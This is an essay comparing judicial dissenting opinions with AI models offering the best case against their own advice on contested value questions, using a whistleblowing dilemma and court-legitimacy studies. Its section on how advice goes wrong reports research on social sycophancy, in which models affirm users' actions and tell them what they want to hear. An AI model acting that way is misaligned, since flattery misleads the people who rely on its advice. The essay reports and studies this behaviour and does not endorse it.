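# Should AI systems surface the strongest dissent from their own conclusions?

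## What would it mean for an AI to publish a dissent from its own conclusion?

In a dissenting opinion, a judge explains why they disagree with the court's decision. Many legal systems publish these opinions alongside the ruling. People ask AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about moral, political and personal matters on which thoughtful people disagree. A model can give its conclusion alone or, like a court that publishes dissents, add the best case against it.

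When the judges of an appeal court disagree, they vote. In the United States, a judge on the winning side usually writes a majority opinion, which decides the case and binds lower courts in later ones. A losing judge may publish a dissent, which binds nobody but can be cited by lawyers and later judges. The legal historian Urofsky (2012), in *Mr. Justice Brandeis and the Art of Judicial Dissent*, describes the majority opinion as the law for the near future and the dissent as a set of markers for the argument that follows. *The Role of Dissenting Opinions*, by the US Supreme Court justice Ginsburg (2007), compares this practice with those of other courts. French courts and the European Court of Justice issue one unsigned judgment and disclose no disagreement. British appeal judges traditionally each gave an opinion, and the result emerged from the set. American practice lies in between, with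 one opinion for the court and freedom for each judge to write separately. Close votes are common in the Supreme Court, where bare majorities of five decided a third of the cases in the term before Ginsburg spoke.

A verdict is the conclusion that a court or an AI model reaches and recommends. A dissent is a reasoned case that the verdict is wrong, and it ends in a different conclusion. A list of caveats is not a dissent, because a reader can accept every caveat and still follow the verdict. A model surfaces a dissent when it presents one alongside its own verdict without being asked.

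Dissent matters most on contested value questions, which are questions about what ought to be done where informed people disagree and no agreed test settles the answer. Engineers may disagree about whether a bridge will carry a given load, but they can test it. No agreed test can settle whether the city should have spent the money on a school instead. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction in MoralChoice, a collection of dilemmas for testing language models. The collection has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly preferable, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither is, such as when a dying mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life.

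### One question, five answers

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) adapts fifty of the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas for its tests. One is about whether to report systematic fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. Suppose an accountant asks this question after finding that her managers bill clients for work nobody did. She signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined the company.

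Part of her question has a legal answer. In the UK, a confidentiality clause is not valid if it tries to stop a worker from making a whistleblowing disclosure, according to the government's guide *Whistleblowing for employees*. In the United States, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, a rule in the online federal code (eCFR), forbids anyone, with limited exceptions, from enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting the securities regulator about a possible violation. Her agreement may therefore not legally prevent the report she has in mind, and a competent answer would start by telling her this. That leaves open whether she should make the report, given her promise, the risk to her job and the chance that she has misread the accounts. A model could answer that part in any of these forms.

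| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Verdict alone | "Report the fraud. Clients are losing money, and the billing will go on until someone outside the company stops it." |
| Hedged verdict | "You should probably report the fraud, though this is a hard decision and much depends on your circumstances." |
| Range of views, no verdict | "Some people put the harm to clients first and would report. Others give more weight to a promise, or to a family that lives on your salary, and would stay silent. Others would raise it inside the company first." |
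| Verdict with objections it rebuts | "Report the fraud. You gave your word, but a promise of confidentiality does not stretch to hiding theft. You may lose your job, but the clients' losses are larger and they never agreed to bear them." |
| Verdict with a dissent left standing | "Report the fraud. Clients are losing money, and the billing will go on until someone outside stops it. The best case against: you promised silence, and you have seen only part of the accounts. You cannot take a report back, and if you have misread the figures, innocent colleagues will pay for it. Finding fraud is the auditors' job, and you do not owe them your livelihood. On this view you should stay silent." |

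The verdict alone is the easiest to act on, but it looks like an answer to a settled question, so the accountant cannot see that other careful advisers would recommend the opposite. The hedged verdict adds a level of confidence but not the reason for the doubt, so she cannot tell which fact or value would change the recommendation.

A range of views shows the accountant how people divide and leaves the choice to her. Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of answer in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*. They hold that on questions without a correct answer, the main danger is that a model steers people toward a conclusion instead of helping them form their own. They propose that a model consult simulated members of a chosen population, summarise their responses, and disclose whose views went into the summary. The accountant would still not know what the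 model itself would recommend, and its answers could still favour one side if it had to choose. Pradhan and colleagues found that two models reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies on public policy. When the researchers forced a choice on the same questions, one model took a strong position on 73% of them and the other on 4%. A range of views can also create false balance, the impression that two sides have equal support when they do not.

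Persuasion researchers would call both of the last two forms two-sided messages, because they mention opposing arguments. If the model rebuts each objection, the accountant learns how it would answer her doubts, but she sees each objection only alongside its rebuttal. In a standing dissent, the model carries the opposing case through to its own conclusion. She can see what she would have to believe (that she may have misread the books) or value (her livelihood above the clients' losses) to decide the other way, and she still has a recommendation. The drawbacks are that the answer is longer and she has to resolve the conflict herself.

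### Where a model's dissent can come from

A judge who dissents has voted against the result. A model has no colleagues on the bench, so its dissent needs another origin.

One possible way to find a dissent is to ask the same model again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer. Scherrer and colleagues gave a model each dilemma repeatedly, in six wordings, and measured how often it chose each action. If the model chooses to report a fraud in seven answers out of ten, that action has an estimated likelihood of 0.7, and the other three answers can be used to develop a dissent. The researchers summarised such splits by their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the likelihood of each action. With two actions and natural logarithms, entropy is zero when all the answers agree, 0.61 for a seven-to-three split and 0.69 for an even one.

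A model's answers sometimes split only because the question was worded differently. Scherrer and colleagues found this in some models, so they scored consistency across wordings separately from uncertainty about the dilemma. Other models kept a clear preference even on ambiguous dilemmas and would yield few minority answers. Equal splits also seem to be rare. Pradhan and colleagues drew six forced choices for each of 1,320 model-question pairs, and only 13 pairs split equally.

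A few minority answers are also weak evidence that the verdict is wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, considered K independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q. They counted a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers stood on each side. The chance of that is

1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p),

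and it approaches certainty as the panel grows, unless the advisers are perfect. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a divided panel in about 61% of cases. The size of the minority is more informative. For fourteen advisers at 70% accuracy, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only about 85% of the time after an eight-to-six vote. None of this carries over neatly to the accountant. The calculation presupposes a correct answer, and repeated answers from one model are not independent, because they share the same training and probably the same blind spots.

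A different model can supply the dissent if it reaches a different verdict. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tried this on a task with known answers, telling real hotel reviews from fake ones. Some participants saw one model's prediction and supporting evidence, followed by a second model's contrary prediction and evidence. Others saw a single model's evidence for and against. The first group followed the main model's mistakes less often. This suggests that a separate source matters, although the outright contrary prediction may explain part of the difference. Dissenting models can be hard to find, however. The two models in the experiment disagreed on only about 10% of the reviews, and Scherrer and colleagues found strong agreement on ambiguous moral dilemmas among the 2023 models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

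The remaining option is to instruct a model to write the opposing case. Pradhan and colleagues asked six models to argue each side of 220 contested questions, and all six argued for whichever side the prompt named. They averaged 3.87 on a scale where 4 means that the text follows the request completely. But a model can write an opposing case on any question, even an easy one, so the case is no sign that the question is close. A minority answer or a second model's verdict is at least some sign, because a model reached it without being told to. Instructed dissent is also devil's advocacy rather than authentic dissent, which comes from someone who holds the view. It is harder to say whether anything a model writes against its own verdict can be authentic.

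### How advice goes wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at the expense of its best judgement. Earlier studies tested whether models agreed with plain falsehoods, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) widened the idea to "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. Contested value questions are vulnerable to social sycophancy because they have no correct answer to check a reply against. A sycophantic model would advise the accountant to stay silent if she wrote that reporting would make her feel like a traitor, but to report if she wrote the same facts in anger. Neither reply would look wrong by itself, so Cheng and colleagues compared models with people, and found that eleven models affirmed users'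 actions about 50% more often than humans did.

Users overrely on a model when they follow its advice and the advice is wrong, and underrely when they reject advice that is right. Reingold and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of a model's wrong predictions that participants accepted. Both concepts require a correct answer, and only part of the accountant's question has one. If she keeps quiet because of a model's false claim that her agreement bars her from contacting the regulator, she has overrelied. If she disbelieves its correct claim that the clause has no force, she has underrelied. Her reliance can't be scored this way on whether she ought to report, so experiments on hotel reviews apply to that choice only by analogy.

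### What judges claim for dissent, and where the comparison fails

Defenders of judicial dissent credit it with three benefits. The first is legitimacy, a lasting belief that the court has the right to decide, as distinct from acceptance of a particular decision. Ginsburg quoted her colleague Antonin Scalia's view that dissents from a court's worst mistakes "augment rather than diminish" its prestige, because people can later see that some of the judges recognised the danger. Critics reply that open disagreement weakens a court's claim that the law required the result, as The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent* argues. The second is later change in the law. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented when the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in 1896, and the Court adopted his view in 1954. The third is the correction of errors, which can begin before a ruling is published. Ginsburg said that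 a dissent by Scalia made one of her majority opinions much better than her first draft.

These benefits depend on features of courts that AI models lack. On a court, the dissent comes from a different judge than the majority opinion, and the vote count also gives readers information. Urofsky recounts that Thomas Jefferson wanted judges to give separate opinions partly so that readers could see whether the bench was divided and weigh the precedent accordingly. When a single model writes both the verdict and the dissent, both come from the same training, so a fact missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

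No higher court reviews a model's advice, either. A dissent in a lower appeal court can alert the Supreme Court to a question it should consider, and a dissent in the Supreme Court can prompt Congress or later justices to change the law. The accountant's conversation has no such readers, and the answer she receives sets no precedent for the next user. The closest equivalent to later legal change is a revision to a model's constitution, the document of principles its developer writes for it. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that such a document record minority versions of a contested provision beside the primary text, with equal standing, so that a scheduled review can promote one of them. That would preserve dissent about the principles, but not about individual pieces of advice.

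The accountant is also free to ignore the model, while the losing party in court must obey the ruling however good the dissent. In their own courtroom comparison, Reingold and colleagues cast the human as the judge and the model's explanation as an argument put to her. If the human is the judge, one of the main reasons for withholding dissents is much weaker. Justice Louis Brandeis, though famous for his dissents, withheld many because he thought it usually more important for a rule of law to be settled than to be right. Advice to one person doesn't settle a rule for anyone else, and that person can act on a dissent the same day.

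Finally, a model has only the user's account, whereas a court hears both parties before any judge dissents. The managers and the colleagues whose jobs are at risk never give their side, so a model that writes a dissent on their behalf has to guess what they would say.

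## Do published dissents make court decisions easier or harder to accept?

Some scholars expect a dissent to make a court ruling harder to accept, and others expect it to help. Accepting a ruling here means being willing to go along with it, whether or not one agrees. In *The dilemma of dissent*, the political scientist Daniel Naurin builds a thought experiment on a US Supreme Court case. The court ruled, by five votes to four, that a woman had waited too long to sue the company that had paid her less than men for the same work, and Justice Ginsburg delivered a sharp dissent aloud in court. Naurin asks whether someone who lost in this way would find the defeat easier to accept if all nine judges had ruled against her.

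### Why a dissent might hurt or help

A dissent may make a ruling harder to accept because it shows that the court had a choice. Naurin quotes the political scientist Martin Shapiro's version of what every court tells the losing party: "You lost because the law required that you should lose." That is hard to believe when four judges read the same law and reached the opposite result. Naurin adds that a ruling can lose authority this way even if the dissent improved it by forcing the majority to sharpen its reasoning.

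Many American judges have worried that published dissents make decisions harder to accept, as Salamone (2011) shows in *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent*. The appeal judge Learned Hand thought that when people learn that even the best-qualified judges disagree, they feel free to ignore the answer if they expect to get away with it. The American Bar Association's canons of ethics discouraged dissents in the highest courts, except over fundamental principle. Chief Justice Earl Warren had the five votes he needed to end school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), but worked for a unanimous opinion because he feared a dissent would encourage white southerners to resist. Charles Evans Hughes, a justice who later became Chief Justice, agreed that unanimity wins public confidence, but did not want judges to fake it by hiding strong disagreements. Part of the public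 seems to share Hand's view of divided courts. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, fewer than half of Americans thought a five-to-four decision carries the same legal weight as a unanimous one, although it does.

The opposing theory comes from research on procedural justice, which holds that people judge a decision partly by how fair the procedure was. Losers have more reason to ask about the procedure than winners, who got what they wanted. A dissent shows them that some of the judges understood their case and agreed with it, so they know they were heard. On this theory, the plaintiff in the pay case would accept her defeat more readily after hearing Ginsburg's dissent than after a unanimous ruling against her.

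The effect could also depend on the issue. Bentsen (2019), in *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*, reasons that a vote count should do little to move people who already hold firm views. On technical matters, most people have no firm view and defer to experts, but they care too little to mind whether the court heard both sides. A dissent could plausibly make a decision easier or harder to accept on the issues in between, where people care about the result but can still change their minds.

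### How courts moved from secrecy to publication

Norway's Supreme Court spent more than four decades fighting proposals in parliament to publish its judges' individual opinions, and Bentsen says a central reason was fear for its reputation. The court has published them since 1863. The share of decisions with a dissent peaked at 29% in 1999 and then settled at about one in five, yet Norwegians have high trust in their legal system. Publication evidently did not ruin the court, although trust in judges has many other causes.

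US Supreme Court judges have always been free to publish dissents, but for a long time they wrote few. John Marshall, who became Chief Justice in 1801, replaced the judges' separate opinions with a single, usually unanimous one. According to Salamone, the court averaged 8.5 dissents per 100 opinions until 1941 and 73 per 100 afterwards. The leading explanation for the increase is that later chief justices, especially Harlan Fiske Stone, cared less about unanimity.

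Germany changed its rules more abruptly. A commission on its nineteenth-century court law had rejected published dissents, arguing that a court's job was to decide cases and uphold the authority of the laws, and that legal scholarship belonged in libraries. *Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts* (2013) recounts that West Germany's Constitutional Court followed that tradition for 19 years, then began to publish dissents in 1970. During the years of secrecy, rumours of a close vote in a case about the treaties for a European Defence Community led the court to disclose that its judges had voted 20 to 2. By 2013, only the constitutional courts of Austria, Belgium, France, Italy and Luxembourg still kept dissents from the public.

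The legal scholar Hjalte Rasmussen wants the EU Court of Justice to publish dissents too, but he accepts that its ban served a legitimate purpose when the European Communities began. The court was new then and had to establish the authority of a new body of law. Lithuania's Constitutional Court likewise waited 15 years before it allowed dissents. If Rasmussen is right, open disagreement harms a new institution more than an established one. That would be a reason for caution about having AI models present dissents from their own conclusions, since the models are newer than any of these courts, but only if people ought to defer to them as they defer to a court.

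### What the survey experiments found

Experiments on this question typically ask people to read a short invented ruling and say whether they accept it. The researcher varies the reported vote among the judges. Earlier work relied on opinion polls. One 1987 study compared polls from before and after 18 Supreme Court decisions and found no effect of unanimity, but only two of the decisions were unanimous.

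Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans about the Florida ballots from the disputed 2000 presidential election. In Salamone's description of the design, each participant read about an outcome they opposed. People who wanted the ballots destroyed read that the ballots would be available for counting, and people who wanted them preserved read that officials had impounded them. Some participants learned that nearly all the judges agreed, and others that the judges had split along party lines. The split made little difference to whether people went along with the outcome.

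That result is weak evidence that dissent is harmless. A party-line split suggests that the judges acted as politicians rather than that they honestly disagreed about the law. The political scientists Zink, Spriggs and Scott also objected that the real Supreme Court had just decided the election in *Bush v. Gore*, and that lingering anger over that decision might have hidden any effect of the experiment.

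They ran their own experiment in 2009 with less contentious material. Political science students at the University of California, Davis, read mock newspaper reports of rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy, each described as either unanimous or decided by the smallest possible majority. Unanimity increased support on all three issues, but later accounts differ on whose support it increased. Salamone reports a gain only among students who already favoured the outcome, while Bentsen reports one among all participants, including opponents. The difference matters because a court has little need to persuade people who already agree with it. The mock reports also varied in whether the court had followed or overturned its precedents, so the students may have reacted to the combination of the vote and the treatment of precedent.

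Salamone tested the effect of the vote alone on 600 people from across the United States. They read about rulings on same-sex unions, on whether employers may read text messages on company phones, and on whether people in a contract dispute must try mediation before they sue. Each description gave the vote as unanimous, eight to one or five to four, or left it out. He included the eight-to-one split because Warren thought that even a single dissenter would give opponents something to rally around, whereas newspaper commentators tend to object only to five-to-four decisions, in which one judge settles the matter for the whole country.

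Between 25% and 30% of people who opposed the ruling on same-sex unions were willing to accept it, regardless of how the vote split. On contract disputes, which few people feel strongly about, 29% of opponents accepted the ruling when they didn't know the vote. About 46% accepted it when the vote was unanimous, and the same share did when it was eight to one.

The phone-privacy ruling gave the most support to the idea that losers want a hearing. Among its opponents, 32% accepted it when told nothing about the vote, about 41% when told it was unanimous and 46% when told it was five to four. With only about 60 or 70 people in each group, chance could explain these differences. Salamone therefore used matching, which compares people with similar characteristics across the groups, and concluded that opponents were more receptive to a divided ruling. His later article, *Judicial Consensus and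 Public Opinion* (2014), keeps that conclusion and attributes the effect to procedural justice. In a companion experiment on federal appeal courts, he found no sign that dissent helped.

In Bentsen's experiment, conducted in late 2016, 1,085 members of a representative Norwegian survey panel gave their views on three issues and rated the country's Supreme Court. They then read three invented rulings. In the asylum case, the court decided whether children whose parents lived in Norway illegally could stay if the state deported the parents. One group read that the court had decided "unanimously", another that it had decided "by a bare majority of three against two judges", and a third read nothing about the vote. Bentsen also varied which side won. The changes in the table compare each group's acceptance with that of the third group.

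| Issue in the invented ruling | Participants' own views | After a 3–2 ruling | After a unanimous ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May children stay if the state deports their parents? | 39% yes, 44% no | +9% | +5%, not significant |
| May employers read messages on work phones? | 21% yes, 72% no | +4%, not significant | No significant change |
| Must neighbours try mediation before going to court? | 91% yes, 4% no | Almost +4%, not significant | +5%, not significant |

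The divided vote did not significantly reduce acceptance of any ruling, and it increased acceptance of the most contentious one. Bentsen had expected opinions on such an issue to be too firm to change. One possible explanation is that when the public is deeply split, people expect the judges to be split too, and a dissent reassures them that the court considered both sides. Another is that asylum is a milder issue in Norway than abortion is in the United States.

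The experiment does not establish that a divided court does better than a united one, because the 9% gain is relative to people who knew nothing about the vote, and unanimity produced a gain of 5% in the same case. The 9% gain was also the only significant one in six comparisons. Bentsen asked whether the rulings were acceptable, not whether the court had been fair, so the experiment did not directly test the procedural justice interpretation. The results fit that interpretation only in part. If dissent consoles losers, it should help them more than winners, yet Bentsen found no significant difference between the two.

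Whether people liked the result affected their acceptance of it far more than the vote did. Among participants who knew nothing about the vote, acceptance of the asylum ruling was 53% lower for its opponents than for its supporters. Trust in the court also had a large effect, with acceptance among opponents almost 50% higher for those who held the court in the highest regard than for those who held it in very low regard. Bentsen measured this trust, the court's legitimacy, before anyone read a ruling, to account for its influence, so the experiment does not show whether dissents strengthen or weaken it over time.

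### Why governments comply less with divided rulings

Unlike a survey participant, a government that loses in a human rights court may have to act on the ruling by paying compensation, prosecuting its own officials or changing a law. The court has few means of forcing it to do so. Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen found that governments in this position comply less when the judges disagree.

The two researchers examined 1,272 orders that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had issued to 21 states. At least one judge had dissented from 80 of them. The researchers' statistical model put the average chance of full compliance at 56% for a unanimous order and 24% for a divided one. The gap appears only in a comparison of similar orders. In the raw figures, dissent seems to make no significant difference, because most of the divided orders were about compensation, which states usually pay.

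The effect was smaller in 3,735 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. States took about five months longer to carry out a judgment if at least one judge had sided with the government, and close to eight months longer if three of the seven judges on a panel had. Compliance typically took about 51 months, so even the longer delay was modest.

These patterns come from real cases, and judges are more likely to split on the ones that governments would resist anyway. In a judgment against Costa Rica, for example, one judge dissented over whether life begins at conception, and the country would probably have resisted that judgment even if he had joined the majority. In eight of the ten Inter-American cases with a dissent, the dissenter was a temporary judge, a post that the accused government can fill. Naurin and Stiansen allowed for several signs of resistance, such as how many objections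 the state had raised before the ruling. But they calculated that an overlooked factor with a correlation of only 0.15 with both dissent and compliance would make the Inter-American result statistically insignificant. They do not claim to have proved that dissent causes the delays.

There is some direct evidence, however, that opponents of a ruling use its dissents against it. When the European court ruled against Britain over prisoners' voting rights in 2005, five of the 17 judges dissented. In a later debate on whether to comply, Lord Scott told the House of Lords that he found the dissenters far more convincing than the majority. In 2015 an Italian court held that Italian judges need follow only settled European case law, and it listed dissenting opinions as one sign that the law was not settled.

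The Norwegian and human rights findings can both be true. Survey respondents lose nothing by calling a ruling acceptable, whereas a government that complies with one may have to spend money and may lose votes. A government also has lawyers who will search the dissent for arguments. The same dissent can therefore reassure a citizen that the court listened and give a minister an excuse for delay. The courts also differed, since Norwegians were judging a national court they already trusted, while the human rights judgments came from international courts ruling that governments had broken the law.

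Someone who asks an AI model for advice is like both a citizen judging whether a court's decision is fair and a government deciding whether to comply with it. An accountant who has found fraudulent bills may think the model's answer is fair, but she also has to decide whether to risk her job. If the model advises her to report the fraud and adds a dissent, she may respect the advice more but be less likely to follow it. That would be a failure for a human rights court, which needs governments to comply, but the accountant doesn't have to obey the model, and hesitating could be useful to her.

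### Votes and arguments

Salamone and Bentsen told people how the judges had voted but not why the minority disagreed, so their results are about the effect of the vote count. An AI model that writes a dissent from its own verdict gives people reasons for disagreeing, but has no vote to report.

*The Political Consequences of Supreme Court Consensus* (Zilis, 2017) considers several ways in which unanimity might win support for a ruling. People may take a unanimous vote as a sign that the policy is uncontroversial and deserves their backing. Those who read the opinions closely may be easier to convince when there is no dissent, because they don't see the counterarguments. Zilis thinks press coverage matters most, since few people read judgments and most learn about rulings from journalists, who cover divided rulings less favorably.

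He tested this on coverage of prominent Supreme Court decisions between 1981 and 2007 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Washington Times*. After allowing for differences between the cases, he estimated that 79% of the coverage of a unanimous ruling would be favourable, compared with 58% for a five-to-four ruling. Reporters also quoted the majority less when the court was divided. A prominent ruling receives about 5,600 words of coverage on average. He estimated that this would include about 448 words from the majority opinion if the ruling was unanimous, but only 168 if four judges dissented.

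Salamone found a similar pattern in newspaper editorials. Newspapers ran more editorials on five-to-four rulings than on eight-to-one rulings, and about five times as many editorials attacking the majority. One example is *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), in which five of the nine justices allowed a city to take private homes, with compensation, for economic development. The case had received little national attention before the decision. Afterwards, 15 of the 23 newspapers in one index ran editorials on it, and 13 of the 15 were critical.

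A slight change in the tone of a report can affect readers' support for a court ruling. In an experiment by Zilis, participants read one of two nearly identical articles about a 1995 ruling that a public university could not refuse to pay for printing a student religious magazine when it paid for other student publications. The articles said either that supporters had "praised" the decision or that opponents had "criticized" it. Those who read about praise supported the ruling more. Respect for the court made people more likely to support the ruling only if they had read about praise.

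A real dissent may therefore make a ruling harder to accept than Salamone's and Bentsen's experiments suggest, because the press reports it along with criticism. A model's dissent reaches the user directly, so it isn't shaped by journalists' preference for conflict, but the user is also more likely to notice the counterarguments.

### When one judge treats the losing side fairly

A single AI adviser is more like a judge sitting alone than a divided panel of judges. It can't show that anyone else sided with the losing side, but it can treat that side with respect. *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?* (Robinson and Evans, 2025) tests whether this kind of fairness changes readers' opinions of a ruling and of the courts.

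They ran two experiments in the United States, with 861 people in 2017 and 1,785 in 2018. Participants in the first watched dashboard-camera footage of a chase in which a police officer forced a fleeing driver off the road and left him paralysed. Those in the second watched an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic; the police later shut the protest down. The researchers chose these scenes because earlier studies had found that people's cultural outlook shapes what they see in them. Everyone then read a mock news story with an excerpt from the court's opinion. The researchers randomly varied which side won and whether the opinion was fair to the loser.

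The fair version said the case was difficult, both sides had good arguments and the court had deliberated at length. It restated the loser's argument, called it a good point and said the winner had exaggerated. The one-sided version said the answer was obvious, the loser's account was wrong and anyone would see the facts as the court did. Participants then rated the fairness of the decision, including whether the judge seemed biased. They also answered questions about the legitimacy of courts, such as whether courts can generally be trusted to do what is right.

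The fair style increased fairness ratings by 5% in the first experiment and 3% in the second. Participants who liked the outcome rated the decision 20% and 33% fairer than those who disliked it. This comparison may understate the importance of style, because participants said whether they agreed with the decision only after reading the opinion, and some may have come to like the result because the judge seemed fair. The fair style had no effect on legitimacy in either experiment.

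The small gains may also overstate the benefit of treating the other side fairly. Robinson and Evans could not write a realistic neutral opinion of the same length, so they compared fair treatment with outright dismissal. Readers may have been giving lower ratings to the judge who said that nobody could reasonably disagree. An AI model that gives a plain verdict without dismissing the alternative might gain less from adding the other side. On the other hand, about a third of the participants did not correctly recall which style they had read. Among those who did, fair treatment had a larger effect on fairness ratings, but still none on legitimacy.

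The topics could also explain part of the weak effect. Robinson and Evans suggest that when a case touches people's identity, they may dismiss generous words from a judge who rules against them as pandering. Among participants who disliked the outcome, fair treatment of the loser did more for strong liberals than for conservatives in the first experiment, but not in the second. Many earlier studies that found large benefits from fair procedure surveyed people about their own dealings with courts or the police. The accountant is closer to those people than to someone reading about a stranger's car chase, because the answer concerns her own job and promise. She may care more about whether the answer deals seriously with her reasons.

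Critics of procedural justice fear that officials will use polite language to make people accept unjust decisions. Robinson and Evans see some good news in their experiments, which suggest that this tactic would mostly fail. The same fear applies to AI companies, which could easily win trust if a few respectful sentences about the other side were enough.

The fair opinion is closer to a verdict with rebutted objections than to a dissent. The judge did not write out the loser's case in full in either experiment.

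## How often do dissents change the law later?

A few US Supreme Court dissents are now more famous than the rulings they opposed, and the law eventually changed in the direction the dissenters wanted. Defenders of dissent often rely on these cases, which show that a losing argument can win later. In some of them, though, the dissent seems to have done little to cause the change.

### Four famous dissents

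In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed a state to segregate railway passengers by race. Justice Harlan, the only dissenter, wrote that "our Constitution is color-blind" and predicted that the ruling would prove as harmful as *Dred Scott*, which had denied citizenship to Black Americans. The Court rejected "separate but equal" in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) without mentioning Harlan. *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent* (Krishnakumar, 2000) found that no Supreme Court opinion cited his dissent until 1961, and that justices began to quote it often only in the late 1980s. Krishnakumar describes the dissent's fame as "a memorial, rather than a source" of the Court's change of heart.

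Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Lochner v. New York* (1905) has a similar history. The majority struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and Holmes accused his colleagues of reading an economic theory into the Constitution. The Court abandoned the *Lochner* doctrine in 1937 and 1938, after the Depression had turned the public against it, but the first citations of Holmes's dissent date from the late 1940s. Since then, justices have mostly cited it to warn against repeating the majority's mistake. Hoeffner reports in *One Hundred Years of Solitude* that Holmes himself thought dissents generally "useless".

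The link is much clearer in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), which upheld a state law against sodomy. Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority and later regretted it. In 1990 he said of rereading the opinions, "I thought the dissent had the better of the arguments" (quoted in Davies 2010, *The Last Word*). Powell had retired by then, and *Bowers* remained law for another 13 years. When the Court overruled it in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), Justice Anthony Kennedy quoted Justice John Paul Stevens's dissent at length and wrote that it "should have been controlling in *Bowers* and should control here".

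Ginsburg's dissent in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the equal pay case in Naurin's thought experiment, had its effect through Congress. Ginsburg argued that workers often can't discover unequal pay within the 180 days the majority allowed for a lawsuit, and she called on Congress to act. Feldman (2019), in *Empirical SCOTUS*, quotes four members of the House who invoked her dissent when debating a bill to reverse the ruling. Congress passed it in January 2009, less than two years after the decision. Congress could reverse the ruling this way because the case concerned an ordinary statute. Undoing the Court's reading of the Constitution, as in *Plessy* or *Bowers*, takes a new majority of justices or a constitutional amendment.

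### Why famous cases give no success rate

People remember these dissents because the dissenters' side won. A list of them leaves out the dissents that failed, so it can't show how often dissents change the law.

It can also be hard to say whether a dissent succeeded. In the 1870s, Justice Stephen Field dissented twice in favour of economic liberties that the majority refused to protect. The Court adopted his ideas during the *Lochner* era, then rejected them again during the New Deal. A scholar counting successful dissents would have included Field's in 1910 but not in 1940.

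Other dissents turned out to be right but gained little fame. Harlan also dissented when the Court struck down an income tax in 1895. A constitutional amendment later settled the question, so later judges did not need his argument. In 1940, Justice Harlan Fiske Stone dissented when the Court let schools force children to salute the flag. The Court reversed itself within three years, and lawyers now quote the new majority opinion instead. Krishnakumar counts a dissent as canonical, meaning that lawyers treat it as an authority, if at least ten later Supreme Court opinions cite it favourably, and neither of these dissents meets that test.

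### What the counts show

Any estimate of how often dissents matter has to include the forgotten ones. The political scientists Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson included them in *How to Lose Cases and Influence People* (2017). According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, they collected 5,795 Supreme Court dissents from 1937 to 2014 and searched later majority opinions for citations of them. They found that 923 of the dissents, about 16%, had at least one favourable or neutral citation. The share will probably rise, because judges had had little time to cite the most recent dissents.

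A judge can cite a dissent without adopting its view. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), for example, Chief Justice William Rehnquist mentioned the "spirited dissents" in an earlier case partly to show how close that decision had been. A judge may also cite a dissent only for a fact or a historical detail.

But citation counts miss some of the influence of dissents. Shortly after the Civil War, the Court ruled that the government could not make paper money legal tender. Justice Samuel Miller dissented. About a year later, the Court reversed itself and repeated one of his arguments without mentioning his dissent. Krishnakumar thinks the justices were embarrassed by the reversal and worried about the Court's legitimacy. She argues that before the New Deal, justices were so reluctant to admit mistakes that they avoided associating themselves with old dissents even when they agreed with them.

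Smelcer (2015), in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, matched 180 dissents with the later majority opinions that overruled the decisions those dissents had opposed. Adoption should be easiest to find in such cases, but only about 40% of the new majorities cited the dissent. Of those 74 citations, 46 were favourable, 26 neutral and two negative. The new majority adopted the dissent's reasoning in at least 15 cases, and did so openly in at least nine of them, including *Lawrence*.

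Even when the Court overruled the decision, the new majority visibly adopted the dissenter's reasoning only about 8% of the time. Overruling is itself rare. Smelcer's 180 dissents would be about 3% of Hinkle and Nelson's total, though the two collections cover slightly different years. The Court can also narrow a precedent without overruling it, and Congress can replace one, so 3% underestimates how many dissenters eventually prevail. But complete victories like the one in *Lawrence* are clearly exceptional.

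A judge can also leave an argument for later courts in a concurrence, which agrees with the result but gives different or additional reasons. Feldman counted citations to earlier separate opinions in majority opinions from the Court's 2016 to 2018 terms, and found 111 to concurrences and 83 to dissents.

### Do the best dissents win?

Hinkle and Nelson reasoned that later judges can only use a dissent they remember, so they tested whether dissents with memorable language get more citations. They used software to count emotional words, adjusting for terms such as "complaint" that carry no emotion in court. They also counted distinctive words, meaning those in the rarest tenth of a comparison vocabulary. Ginsburg used two such words when she compared striking down part of a voting rights law to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm.

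Later majority opinions cited dissents more often when the dissents contained more negative emotion and more distinctive words. Positive emotion made no significant difference, and neither did ending with "I dissent" instead of the customary "I respectfully dissent". The researchers used the omission of "respectfully" as a sign of how strongly the judge felt.

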